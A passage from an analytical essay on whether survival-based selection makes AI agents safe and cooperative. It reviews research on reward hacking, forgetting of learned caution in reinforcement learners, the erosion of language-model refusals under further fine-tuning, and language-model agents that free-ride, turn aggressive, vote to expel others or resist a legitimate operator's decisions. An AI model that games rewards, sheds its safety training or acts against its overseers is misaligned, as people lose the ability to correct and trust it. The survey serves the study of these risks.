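The coin collectors did what their rewards encouraged and starved. This resembles reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a measure without achieving what its designers wanted. Dodgson and colleagues argue that selection by survival makes reward hacking "evolutionarily unstable", because a strategy that games the score without helping the system persist will use up the resource it depends on and eliminate itself.

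The evidence comes from the experiment in which a language model tried to free up storage in networks of simulated computers. Three lineages started from the same small model, and each went through 13 versions. Each version produced about 4,500 records from successful attempts, which went into the training data for later versions. The first lineage trained on the records of all earlier versions, and the share of storage it freed rose from 2.5% to 16.9%. The second eventually trained only on the three most recent sets of records, and its share rose from 3.4% to 12%.

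The third lineage switched to the three best-performing sets, whatever their age. It reached 13.9% in version 11, but by version 13 it had fallen back to its starting point of 4.5%. Dodgson and colleagues think that selecting only for peak performance eroded the ordinary skills that the best strategies relied on. This is plausible but hard to establish from one lineage. The last two versions also trained on the same three sets, so the second poor result adds little evidence to the first.

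Some of the learning generalized. Although the first lineage was trained on Linux, its final version freed 15.7% of the storage on Windows systems, compared with 3.6% for the original model. Selection by results also ruled out one familiar way of cheating, because code that merely looked convincing freed no space.

The broader claim about reward hacking is much weaker. Storage was itself a proxy for survival. A model that freed no space would not have disappeared, because the researchers decided which records to keep and which model to run next. The prompt also stated the goal, so survival was not the only guidance.

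A hack eliminates itself only if its users suffer the damage it causes. In this experiment they often didn't, because the program replaced any network that a model wrecked. The model was like a fisher who gets a full lake after emptying one. The selection rule kept any attempt that gained space at the time, and Dodgson and colleagues acknowledge that it did not explicitly favor strategies that would keep working later.

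One of their results may be a mild case of the problem. In the first lineage, the share of code that eventually ran rose from 21% to 85%, while the share that worked at the first attempt fell from 11% to zero. Dodgson and colleagues think the models learned to write failing code deliberately, because error messages are informative. The training method could also explain the change. A run without errors produced three records, and each attempt to correct an error added another. Every record from a successful run received equal credit, so successful runs with errors contributed more records to the next training set. A habit of failing first could therefore spread even if it freed no extra space.

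Real survival pressure would remove only the hacks that harm survival. Dodgson and colleagues made the model work out how to reach neighbouring machines, partly to see how long the model would take to unlearn its trained refusal to write potentially destructive code. A developer might badly want to keep that refusal, but losing it helps a lineage that depends on acquiring storage.

Bailey's experiment is a fairer test, because extinction was permanent. Animals that altered their offspring's rewards could have raised those rewards without living any better. Under stable conditions, Bailey found no systematic increase, and suggests that the need to survive may have limited the rewards. When coins increased slowly and bodies could evolve, some populations collected great quantities of coins without dying out. Their animals became smaller and shorter-lived, and their numbers grew very large.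 Bailey calls this "reward co-operation" rather than hacking, and leaves open what would happen in a more complex world. In the 80 populations with fixed rewards, excessive coin collecting was unstable, but it ended only when the animals went extinct.

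## Whether the lesson lasts once the deaths stop

A fisher that has learned to take 50 tons a month no longer sees its lake collapse. If it keeps learning, it learns only from months with a full lake and a good catch, and nothing in that recent experience explains why it stops at 50. Premise 2 requires it to stay careful even without recent evidence of the danger.

Whether it does depends partly on how it stores what it has learned. Suppose it keeps a table with a separate entry for every combination of stock and catch. The entry for emptying a 40-ton lake changes only when the fisher empties a 40-ton lake, so the warning stays in place for as long as the fisher obeys it. But most problems have far too many states for a table, and researchers use a neural network instead. In a network every estimate depends on the same shared set of numbers, so training on one state shifts the estimates for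 others. A network that trains on new material can therefore lose what it learned from the old, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. ("Catastrophic" describes the loss of memory here, whatever its consequences.)

### A hill with two cliffs

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, first circulated in 2016, gave what seems to be the first clear demonstration that forgetting can undo an agent's caution. Their agents used Q-learning. The learner estimates a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, which is the total discounted reward to expect from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. If the step brings a reward r and leads to a new state s′, the learner moves Q(s, a) towards the target

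r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. In a deep Q-network, or DQN, a neural network computes these estimates. It trains on random samples from a replay buffer, a store of past steps that typically discards the oldest as new ones arrive.

The demonstration is a toy problem called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right. Its position, s, is between 0 and 1, and each episode starts with s between 0.25 and 0.75. Every turn, the player moves 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise of about the same size, and receives a reward of s, so it earns more the higher it stands. If it goes above 1 or below 0, it falls off and the episode ends. The simple solution is to move right until some point short of the edge and turn back whenever the player is past that point.

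The DQN quickly found a good policy and stopped falling. With further training, it collapsed into moving right from every position and walked off the edge. Early in training, the replay buffer contains plenty of falls, so the network learns low values for rightward steps near the top. Once the agent turns back in time, safe steps gradually push the falls out of the buffer. The remaining steps all fit the pattern that reward increases further to the right. With no falls left to contradict this, the value estimates near the edge can drift upwards until the agent falls again and has to relearn the danger.

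Increasing the penalty for dying doesn't solve the problem, because a penalty of any size affects the network only while the buffer still holds some deaths. Saunders and colleagues ran into the same problem in the video game Pong, where they forbade the agent to move its paddle near the bottom of the screen. The penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, but the agent never stopped breaking the rule.

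To find out why, Saunders and colleagues counted how often an agent attempted forbidden moves while a separate program blocked them. While it was learning, the agent made about 1.2 attempts per 100 episodes. Pong agents choose their moves partly at random, which might have explained the attempts, but when the agent always took its top-rated move, the rate rose to 7.9 per 100 episodes. The attempts stopped completely only when the researchers removed the randomness and switched off learning. In the agent that kept learning, the probability of a forbidden move kept swinging between one in a billion and 0.3 long after it had mastered the game. Switching off learning is therefore a solution only when the agent doesn't need to learn anything more.

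A bigger buffer mostly delays the problem. If the learner keeps every step and samples them evenly, 100 falls make up 1% of the first 10,000 steps but only 0.001% of the first ten million. More surprisingly, Lipton and colleagues also tried sampling the fatal states more often than the rest, and this did no better than the ordinary DQN. Perhaps examples of the fall itself teach too little about the steps before it, when the agent can still turn round. *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018) describes a related attempt with an agent that still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of steps. Restarting some episodes from the starting points of earlier failures made the agent more cautious but did not improve its average reward.

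### Learning to fear the edge

Lipton and colleagues' own remedy, intrinsic fear, gives the agent a warning before the fatal step. It adds a second memory and a second network to the DQN:

1. When the agent dies, the program puts the last few states before the death into a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode into a safe buffer. The number of steps that count as "the last few" is the fear radius.
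2. A second network, the fear model, trains on equal numbers of states from the two buffers. It learns to estimate F(s), the probability that a state s leads to death within the fear radius.
3. The learner subtracts this estimate from the target for Q, which becomes r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′). (The published formula leaves out the discount factor.) The fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty, and rises gradually from zero at the start of training.

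The danger buffer can keep every death because deaths are rare. Half of the fear model's training examples come from this buffer, however long ago the last death was, so its estimate of the danger near the edge stays high. The agent then receives a penalty whenever it comes close to the edge, and can learn from the penalty without falling. The fear model plays a similar role to inherited pain in animals, but it is trained on the agent's own deaths.

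In Adventure Seeker, where the ordinary reward per turn is at most 1, Lipton and colleagues set the fear radius to 5 steps and the fear factor to 40. All the agents with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. The method also did far better than the ordinary DQN at Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, but only with a radius of 20. With a short radius, some agents got their first warning five moves before the pole fell, too late to save it.

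The results in Atari games were more mixed. Intrinsic fear improved the score in all three games they tried, and in Asteroids it also reduced deaths. In Seaquest, a game about a diver who shoots fish and has to surface for air, the agent scored much more but died about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have found a strategy that exchanges deaths for points. That is possible because fear enters the calculation as a price, and a large enough reward can outweigh it. (The fear factor in the Atari games was only 0.5.)

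They also prove a limit on how much reward the agent can lose because of the fear penalty. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone. Then an agent that does as well as possible with the penalties included earns an average reward per step at most λε below the best possible. This is because the penalties lower the original best policy's average score by at most λε. The new policy scores at least as well as that with the penalties included, and removing them can't lower its score.

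The bound is useful only if the best policy stays well away from danger. With a fear factor of 40 and ε at one in a thousand, the loss is at most 0.04. If ε is one in forty, the bound is 1, which is all the available reward. A fisher that leaves 50 tons in a lake with a collapse point of 5 tons fits the assumption well. Lipton and colleagues' robot barber fits it badly, because it earns more for a closer shave and disaster lies just beyond the best one. The theorem also limits only the lost reward, not the number of times the agent will die.

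### Writing the fatal mistakes down

Storing a list of forbidden actions outside the network avoids the forgetting altogether. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) adds such a list to PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and calls the result ShieldPPO. After each catastrophic mistake, the program records the state and the action. If the agent is ever in that state again, the program removes that action from its options, so the agent can't repeat it however much the network's estimates drift.

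ShieldPPO was tested in LavaGrid, where an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal worth 10 points and loses 1,000 if it steps into lava. About 94% of episodes contain no lava, and each of the others has one of an enormous number of possible lava layouts. The agent can't see the lava, only a code for the layout (the rarest layouts share one code). ShieldPPO never repeated a mistake and was the only method to settle on the optimal policy. All the others repeated at least one mistake within the first 200 episodes. Ordinary PPO and two risk-averse agents mostly learned to stand still. The risk-averse agents made even fewer mistakes than ShieldPPO because they hardly ever moved. When ten agents shared a single list, they reached the optimal policy about ten times faster than ten agents with separate lists.

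The guarantee rests on three assumptions, which Shperberg and colleagues admit are strong:

- The environment has distinct states that can recur exactly. An entry against emptying a 40-ton lake would not stop a fisher from emptying a 41-ton one.
- The list is short enough to store.
- Something tells the agent which action was the mistake. If a car enters a bend too fast to stay on the road, the last turn of the wheel before the crash is the wrong thing to forbid.

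To save memory, they suggest deleting mistakes that rarely come up, since a better policy won't repeat most of its early mistakes. But this could bring the original problem back. A fatal action the agent has avoided for years is the kind of entry this rule would delete, and if the network has drifted in the meantime, nothing would stop the agent from trying it again.

### When later experience contradicts the lesson

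So far, the agent's later experience has contained no deaths, but nothing in it has contradicted the lesson either. The warden who restocks the lake every night creates a harder test. Emptying the lake now yields a large catch and never kills the agent, so even a fisher with a perfect memory would collect evidence against caution.

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, work out how long a rule of conduct would survive this. Their agent first spends time in an environment where people always reward it for keeping the rule in a certain situation. It then moves to a sandbox that rewards only completing the task, even if that means breaking the rule. The agent keeps count of both kinds of reward. After h lessons in favour of the rule and n against it, an agent that began with no leaning either way breaks the rule with probability

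(1 + n) / (2 + h + n)

This reaches one half when n equals h, so reversing the habit takes as many contrary lessons as forming it took. The first violation, which matters more than the reversal when the error is fatal, comes much sooner. After 1,000 lessons in favour, the agent will more likely than not break the rule at least once within the first 37 contrary lessons. Ten times as many lessons in favour delay the first violation only about threefold. If a developer runs 100 copies of the agent at the same time, the first violation among them comes roughly ten times sooner than for one copy, provided the original training was long enough.

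An agent with a short memory does worse. If each new lesson moves its probability of breaking the rule a tenth of the way towards whatever was just rewarded, seven contrary lessons are enough to reverse the habit, even after a million lessons that supported it.

Brennan and colleagues found the same contrast in small neural networks that had received about 139 lessons in each situation. After 21 contrary lessons per situation, a network that kept replaying its whole history broke the rule 12% of the time. Similar networks that trained only on the newest observation broke it more than 97% of the time after an average of 3.5 such lessons.

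A hard prohibition, such as an entry in ShieldPPO's list, doesn't erode, but experience can't correct it either. In the model of Brennan and colleagues, only copies that take the rewarded action survive each round. If the environment rewards the forbidden action 5% of the time, a population that never takes it lasts 20 encounters on average. Forgetting is also useful when the world really has changed. If the warden is going to restock the lake forever, a fisher that still takes 50 tons is giving up fish for no reason.

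### Safety training in language models

The old result partly carries over to large language models. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 found that further training on harmless material can erode this behaviour. As with the danger buffer, keeping old examples in the training largely prevents the loss. But the language models learned from examples of good answers rather than from deaths, and their old examples disappeared because someone changed the training data, whereas in Adventure Seeker the agent's own success removed them.

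Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, gave the model LLaMA2-7B safety training and then trained it on 5,000 school maths problems. Afterwards it gave unsafe answers to 66% of harmful requests. Mixing in 250 stored safety examples and penalising the model for departing from its original outputs on them cut this to 0.5%, though its maths score fell from 24.8% to 22%. When the later training used film reviews instead, the model gave unsafe answers to only 6.2% of the requests, even without stored examples.

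Replay can also make a model too cautious. In a harder version of the maths test, a tenth of the new training data was harmful. Replay held unsafe answers to 2.3%, but the model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 1.3% without replay. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) likewise found that adding more safety examples doesn't always improve safety and can lead to needless refusals. Another approach is to filter the new data. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), leaving out the examples that would have changed the network's weights most reduced the success rate of attacks on LLaMA-3.1 from 44.2% to 18.3%.

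How well refusals last also depends on how the model learned them. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, found that half of one Llama model's answers to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". A network learns a stock refusal like this about as quickly as an arbitrary fixed sentence, within roughly 100 training steps, and they argue that such a narrow habit is also easy to overwrite. Refusals that explained what was wrong with the particular request held up better, but they still weakened considerably. After training on 10,000 harmless examples, Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful answers rose from 42% to 80% if it had learned stock refusals, and from 35% to 61% if it had learned reasoned ones.

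The main evidence on the other side comes from Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. They tested Qwen2.5 models after reinforcement learning on maths or programming problems with checkable answers, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The rate of harmful answers fell by 3 percentage points on average, whereas it rose by 25 points in two models that had instead learned to imitate worked solutions. They explain this with a theorem that, under such a penalty, the ideal result of training only reweights the answers the model could already give, according to how often they succeed. If success at the task is unrelated to safety, average safety stays the same.

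Although the average rate fell on the largest set of harmful requests, four of the six models trained by reinforcement became slightly worse, and the rate for the 32-billion-parameter model rose from 9.9% to 15.7%. Much of the average fall came from two models that started from a maths model with a rate of 62.6%, so they had little safety to lose. Training the same 32-billion-parameter model by imitation instead raised its rate more, to 27.5% in one case and 50.3% in the other. Forgetting therefore looks like a common result of further training, but its severity depends heavily on the method.

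Two other studies suggest that trained behaviour can last. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compared two versions of Qwen3-32B, one of which had an extra training stage before alignment training. In a single run, that version lost much less of its trained behaviour during later harmless training. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) calls alignment "selectively sticky". Fine-tuning can easily weaken safety behaviour, but some trained decisions persist even when a legitimate operator tells the model to decide otherwise, and further fine-tuning sometimes makes this resistance worse.

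These experiments used open models of at most 32 billion parameters, and none of them measured how many contrary lessons it takes to undo a given number of original ones. Brennan and colleagues propose to measure this by training an open language model first on human judgments of its conduct and then on task success alone, with and without replay, and tracking how long the rule lasts.

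## Whether the strategies that survive are cooperative

A fisher that permanently learns not to empty the lake may still not cooperate with other fishers. Five fishers can save a shared lake by taking 10 tons a month each. One of them can also save it by driving the other four away and taking all 50 tons alone. The lake stays full in both cases, so a fisher that dies only when the lake is empty gets no signal in favour of sharing. Premise 3 needs a further reason to expect the survivors to be cooperative.

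### Saving the field by clearing it of rivals

Learning agents have found the unfriendly solution by trial and error. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) built a game in which agents collected apples in a walled field. Apples grew back faster when other apples were nearby, and a patch picked bare stayed bare until the episode ended. Each agent was a separate deep Q-network, the kind of learner that walked off the hill in Adventure Seeker, and its only reward was the apples it picked itself. It could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps. Firing earned no reward and took a little time.

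An agent on its own learned to harvest sustainably, but groups went through three phases. For about the first 900 episodes, the agents got better at finding apples, hardly used the beam, and left the field healthy. Then they became so good at picking that they stripped the field about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random. From around episode 1,500 the harvest recovered, and it eventually rose slightly above its original level.

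Much of the recovery came from the beam. When apples were scarce, agents learned to shoot rivals and take the apples those rivals would have taken. Because some agents were always out of the game, fewer were picking, and the apples had time to grow back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents learned much less sustainable policies. In another experiment, only one agent out of twelve could fire. It took over a territory, harvested sustainably inside it, and collected more apples than the others.

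This is close to what the argument from repeated death describes. The field collapsed repeatedly, the reset let the agents survive each collapse, and they eventually stopped ruining it. But they did so largely by excluding one another, and inequality rose on maps where they could close off part of the field.

Territories don't have to be hostile, though. Perolat and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people playing a similar game often cooperated by dividing the resource among themselves. A border that everybody accepts protects the apples as well as one that somebody defends with a beam, so the number of apples left doesn't show which kind of border protected them.

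### When restraint towards others pays

An agent that can't drive the others away has to live with them, and it may then benefit from restraint because of how they will respond. The standard model of this is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3 (R). If both defect, each earns 1 (P). If only one defects, the defector earns 5 (T, the temptation payoff) and the other earns 0 (S). In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does.

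Repetition changes this if a defection has later costs. Let δ be the weight of each round relative to the one before it. Suppose one player follows a rule that economists call Grim, which is to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect for ever. A partner that always cooperates earns R in every round, worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A partner that defects earns T once and P in every later round, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

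δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With these payoffs the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. Grim is the strongest possible punishment for a defection (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*). So if δ is below the threshold, no threat of later defection can keep two self-interested players cooperating.

Above the threshold, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. The best reply to a partner that always defects is still to defect, however large δ is, so two defectors can keep defecting forever. A player that doesn't know what kind of partner it faces needs a larger δ before cooperation is worth the risk. If it thinks its partner is equally likely to play Grim or to always defect, the threshold rises to 0.6.

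Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers in which 2,415 people played prisoner's dilemmas. After each round the game continued with a known probability, which served as δ and was zero in one-round games. People played many games, so they could learn from experience. In the opening round of their first game, 34% cooperated when δ was below the threshold and 51% when it was above. By the seventh game, the figures were 14% and 49%. In that game, 56% cooperated when δ also passed the stricter threshold for players who are unsure of their partner.

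People adapted better to the game with experience, but mostly by learning to stop cooperating when it didn't benefit them. About half still defected in the first round even when cooperation was beneficial.

### Deaths that punish and deaths that don't

When one of these games ends at random, the effect on the players is like that of a death that strikes regardless of conduct. If a player discounts the future by γ and also has a probability d of dying in each round whatever anyone does, then

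δ = γ(1 − d)

A player with a γ of 0.9 starts above the threshold of 0.5 and falls below it once the risk of death passes 44% a round. People also cooperate less when the game is more likely to end. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate how many players would cooperate in the opening round of their fifteenth game if the temptation to defect were half as large as in the example above. Their estimate is 81% when the chance of another round is 89.5%, and 20% when it is 10.5%.

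*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies. A higher risk of extinction leads people to discount the future more heavily, which weakens their incentive to make long-term investments, including those that would prevent extinction. A training environment that kills agents often and at random should therefore, if anything, make them less cooperative.

The effect can reverse if defection causes the deaths. Suppose each round with a defection kills both players with probability q, and that death is worth zero. A defector still collects its 5, but it may not live to collect anything afterwards. If defection always kills, P drops out of the formula and the threshold becomes (T − R)/T, which is 0.4. A player with a δ of 0.45 has no reason to cooperate in the original game, but it does once q is above about 31%, at least with a Grim partner.

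The improvement is fairly small. A player that defects against Grim can expect a payoff of only 1 per round anyway, so it loses little more by dying. Mutual defection also remains stable. If its partner will defect regardless, a player faces the same risk of death whatever it does, so it may as well defect too.

Game theorists call a game "stochastic" if the players' choices can change the environment they play in, as overfishing changes a lake. Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues (2023) write in *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* that past work suggests this feedback can reinforce cooperation. *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020) models how long collapse and recovery take compared with how far ahead the players look, how much damage the collapse does, and how many players there are.

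The number of players matters because each one bears only part of the harm it causes. When one of the five fishers takes an extra 10 tons, the next month's stock is 20 tons smaller, but an equal share of that loss is only 4 tons.

### A disaster that the whole group shares

*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes an experiment in which Milinski and colleagues (2008) tested how people behave when one disaster threatens a whole group. Six players received €40 each and put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they hadn't paid in. If it fell short, they lost all their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version of the game.

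If the players split the target evenly, each pays €20 and keeps €20 for certain. If nobody pays, each keeps an average of €4 when the risk is 90%, €20 when it is 50% and €36 when it is 10%. On average, splitting the target therefore leaves players with five times as much as not paying at 90% risk, the same at 50% and less at 10%.

People did respond to the risk. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of the groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, and none did when it was 10%. But the other half failed at 90% even though the players knew the odds. Most of the groups that Milinski and colleagues studied narrowly missed the target, which *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* (Abou Chakra and Traulsen, 2012) calls the worst possible result. These players had given up nearly half of their money and still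 faced the disaster.

Huynh and colleagues explain why a shared threat doesn't guarantee cooperation. If the risk is at least 50%, a group in which everyone pays €20 is stable, because no player can do better by paying less. A group in which nobody pays is also stable, at every risk short of certainty, because a single player's €40 can't reach the target. A severe enough threat therefore turns a game in which defection always wins into a coordination game, in which the players can still settle on paying nothing and miss the target.

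A second result matters more for the argument from repeated death. All six players face the same fund and the same odds, so whoever pays less than another player can expect to end up with more, whether the group succeeds or fails. (The only exception is when the group fails and the disaster is certain, since everyone then ends with nothing.)

Huynh and colleagues then gave this game to five current language models that a company might deploy in large numbers. In each game, six copies of one model played together, each starting with 40 units. The games covered eleven levels of risk, from 0% to 100%. The table gives each model's results over 110 games. A group that played optimally at every level would average 25.5 units per player.

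| Model | Units paid per player at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Expected payoff per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

All the models except Grok 4.20 paid about 20 units, an equal share, at every risk above zero, so they paid almost as much to avert a 10% risk as a 90% one. A very cautious player might do that, since the disaster would leave it with nothing, but caution can't explain why four of the five models also paid when there was no risk. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid almost nothing at zero risk when told that only their own payoff mattered, but they still paid about 20 units at 10%. When asked separately, three of the models could usually tell which plan earned more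 at a given risk, but this hardly affected how they played.

These models look cooperative, but their cooperation depends little on the danger and fails in odd ways. Grok 4.20 kept contributing to a fund that had already reached its target. Qwen3-235B contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and then almost always contributed nothing in the last, so its groups fell just short of the target. Each group would have succeeded if every player had repeated its previous move.

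A habit like this can make a group of better players fail. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target on its own, but with one Qwen3-235B player in the group, it succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Gemini contributes exactly the equal share, which leaves no margin if a partner drops out in the last round.

### What selection favours within and between groups

The five models don't change between games, so Huynh and colleagues calculated what would happen if selection acted on them. In their calculation, agents tend to switch to the model used by a higher earner, much as fishers with a better policy take over the lakes of those that died.

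When the whole population is a single group of six, selection favours Qwen3-235B, the model that pays least compared with its partners. This is bad for the group. At a 90% risk, groups reach the target 47% of the time under selection, compared with 76% if someone picks the model at random. The result changes once the population has seven or eight agents, which form groups of six at random. Selection then favours Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk. In a single group, a player that pays less always looks better than its partners, even if it has lowered its own payoff. In a larger population, agents also compare themselves with members of other groups, and those in a failed group look poor by comparison. (At low risk, Qwen3-235B wins in populations of both sizes.)

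The ranking holds under stronger selection and in larger populations, but it can change if selection is weak or if one of the five models is removed from the contest.

Selection within a single group can spread a trait that drives the whole population extinct, because individuals with the trait do better than their neighbours until the end. Biologists call this evolutionary suicide. On a shared lake, a fisher that takes 20 tons earns more than those that take 10. If the others copy it because it earns more, they empty the lake in a month.

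If groups live or die together and the surviving groups start new ones, selection between groups can work against this. Huynh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Celiktemel and colleagues, who let the prompts of language-model agents evolve. The prompts collapsed into defection under selection on individuals but stayed prosocial under selection on groups.

But selection on groups favours whatever gets a group selected, which need not be kindness. In a classic experiment, Wade bred flour beetles by selecting whole groups for either large or small numbers. After nine rounds, groups in the lines selected for large numbers averaged 178 beetles, and those in the lines selected for small numbers averaged 20, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*.

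A small population puts less strain on its food supply, but its size may not be the result of restraint. Flour beetles can keep their numbers down by laying fewer eggs or by eating the eggs of others. *Sublethal Exposure to Diatomaceous Earth Increases Net Fecundity of Flour Beetles* describes egg cannibalism as a well-known way these insects regulate their population, and reports that suppressing it helped one species produce more offspring. Wade's selection for small groups therefore probably favoured cannibals. Like Perolat and colleagues' apple pickers, the beetles could reduce the pressure on a resource by removing one another.

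Selection under the same rules can produce opposite results in different agents. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) summarises an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in which language-model agents played a repeated game about giving to one another. In each of ten generations, the top half survived and advised the newcomers that replaced the rest. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased among those built on GPT-4o, and didn't reliably increase among those built on Gemini 1.5. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that selection may not be the cause. The newcomers wrote their own strategies, and a model may tend to drift towards kinder or meaner ones as it rewrites them.

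A parasite depends on its host much as a fisher depends on its lake, and biologists have tracked one parasite that became less deadly. In 1950 Australia released the myxoma virus to control its wild rabbits. The original strain killed an estimated 99.8% of the rabbits it infected, and the virus reduced the rabbit population by over 90%, according to *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*.

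Within two years, slightly milder strains had taken over, even though people kept releasing the deadlier ones. *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* explains that mosquitoes pick up the virus from sores on an infected rabbit's skin, so milder strains, which leave the rabbit alive longer, have more chances to spread. These first milder strains still killed 90–99% of infected rabbits, and the strains that later dominated killed 60–95%.

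This restraint lasted only while it helped the virus spread. The rabbits were evolving resistance, which probably drove selection for a more virulent virus, according to *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain*. Researchers can measure changes in virulence by infecting laboratory rabbits, which haven't evolved this resistance. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* reports that some strains from the 1990s killed laboratory rabbits faster than the original virus had, by causing their immune systems to collapse. A fisher selected in the same way would leave fish in the lake only as long as this increased its own catch.

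### Language models that share a lake

Language models might have learned from their training to cooperate over a shared resource, without having to die first. In Piatti and colleagues' main GovSim results from 2024, however, only five of thirteen models ever kept a resource going for the full twelve months. GPT-4o did best, with a survival rate of 53.3%.

Poor foresight seems to have caused much of the overuse. The agents survived significantly longer when the prompt stated that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than the sustainable amount. Letting them talk to one another reduced overuse by 21%. But a greedy newcomer could still undo a community that had learned to cooperate. Piatti and colleagues gave four GPT-4o agents three months to settle into cooperation, then added a fifth told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell to 33.3%.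 In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then took less after the others talked to it.

Results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models free-ride in public goods games, leaving others to pay for something that everyone enjoys. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put agents in a simulated world where they had to find energy and compete for it. Only agents built on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash turned aggressive. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents use up a limited budget by producing text, and stop operating when it runs out. In the competitive version, some made self-serving recommendations to other agents.

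Generosity can also be fatal. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) compared groups of agents prompted to be altruistic or selfish. In an earlier version with simple programmed agents, altruists kept the stock going longer when it grew slowly. When the agents were language models and the stock grew quickly, selfish groups built on smaller models often outlived altruistic ones, because altruists sometimes took too little and starved. An agent that learned only from deaths in that environment would become less generous.

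Rehm's fisheries show in the most detail how recent models behave when some of them may have to die. They use eight models from four companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. In the easiest fishery, where the lake can supply 50 units a round and the five agents need only 35, 52.5% of communities reached the end without anyone starving. This rose to 75% when the agents could write and pass laws, although the difference is no longer statistically significant after correction for six comparisons. When the supply gradually fell to slightly less than the agents needed, only 5% of communities succeeded, with or without laws.

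In the harshest fishery, no community succeeded without laws, and only one in 40 did with them. The lake there can eventually feed only four agents, so a community could have saved itself by expelling one member in time. Across all three fisheries, 16.9% of the agents' proposals would have expelled a member named in the law's preview, but the agents passed only 1.6% of these, compared with 35.4% of proposals to limit catches.

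This apparent loyalty depended heavily on whether the voters could see a victim. Rehm had the models vote on different versions of a law that could remove a member. 8% voted in favour when the preview named an agent that would be removed immediately, compared with 55% when the removal would happen only in a later round, so that the preview showed no victim. Showing the voters the law's full code didn't close the gap, even though most of them described the removal in their own words.

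The agents were also much more willing to sacrifice others than themselves. In seven of the eight models, agents were more likely to support their own bill when the preview showed it would remove another agent than when it would remove them. The difference was largest for Qwen 3.5 122B, which voted for its own bill 85% of the time when the preview named another agent and 3% when it named Qwen itself.

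Expulsion wasn't a dependable way to survive, either. When Rehm let a single agent pass laws without a vote, every expulsion bill passed, but only 15% of communities avoided starvation. Timing may have mattered, since all seven communities that first removed an agent in the first three rounds survived without starvation, compared with one of the six that waited until the seventh round or later. These numbers are small, and a community healthy enough to act early might have survived anyway.

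Suppose a developer trained new agents on the records of the communities in which nobody starved. In the harshest fishery with extended reasoning, every such community had removed members, so agents trained on those records would learn to expel their neighbours. The version with a common treasury posed the same threat of starvation, but nearly all such communities there had kept everyone by sharing the savings, so agents trained on their records would learn to share.

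## Whether the agent comes to value cooperation or only to avoid the penalty

An agent that learned to share from those records might go on sharing for any of several reasons, and we couldn't tell which from its catch. Premise 4 requires that it share because it has adopted cooperation as an aim, so that it still cooperates when nothing threatens it.

### Three fishers with the same catch

Suppose five fishers share the 100-ton lake and take the sustainable 10 tons a month each. A lamp on a buoy turns red whenever fewer than 50 tons of fish remain. Three of the fishers have died many times, with resets, and each of those deaths came soon after the lamp turned red. All three would take more fish if nothing held them back, but they have learned different things:

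- The steward wants the lake to go on feeding everyone who fishes there.
- The survivalist wants to stay alive, and knows that an empty lake would kill it.
- The avoider keeps away from whatever turns the lamp red.

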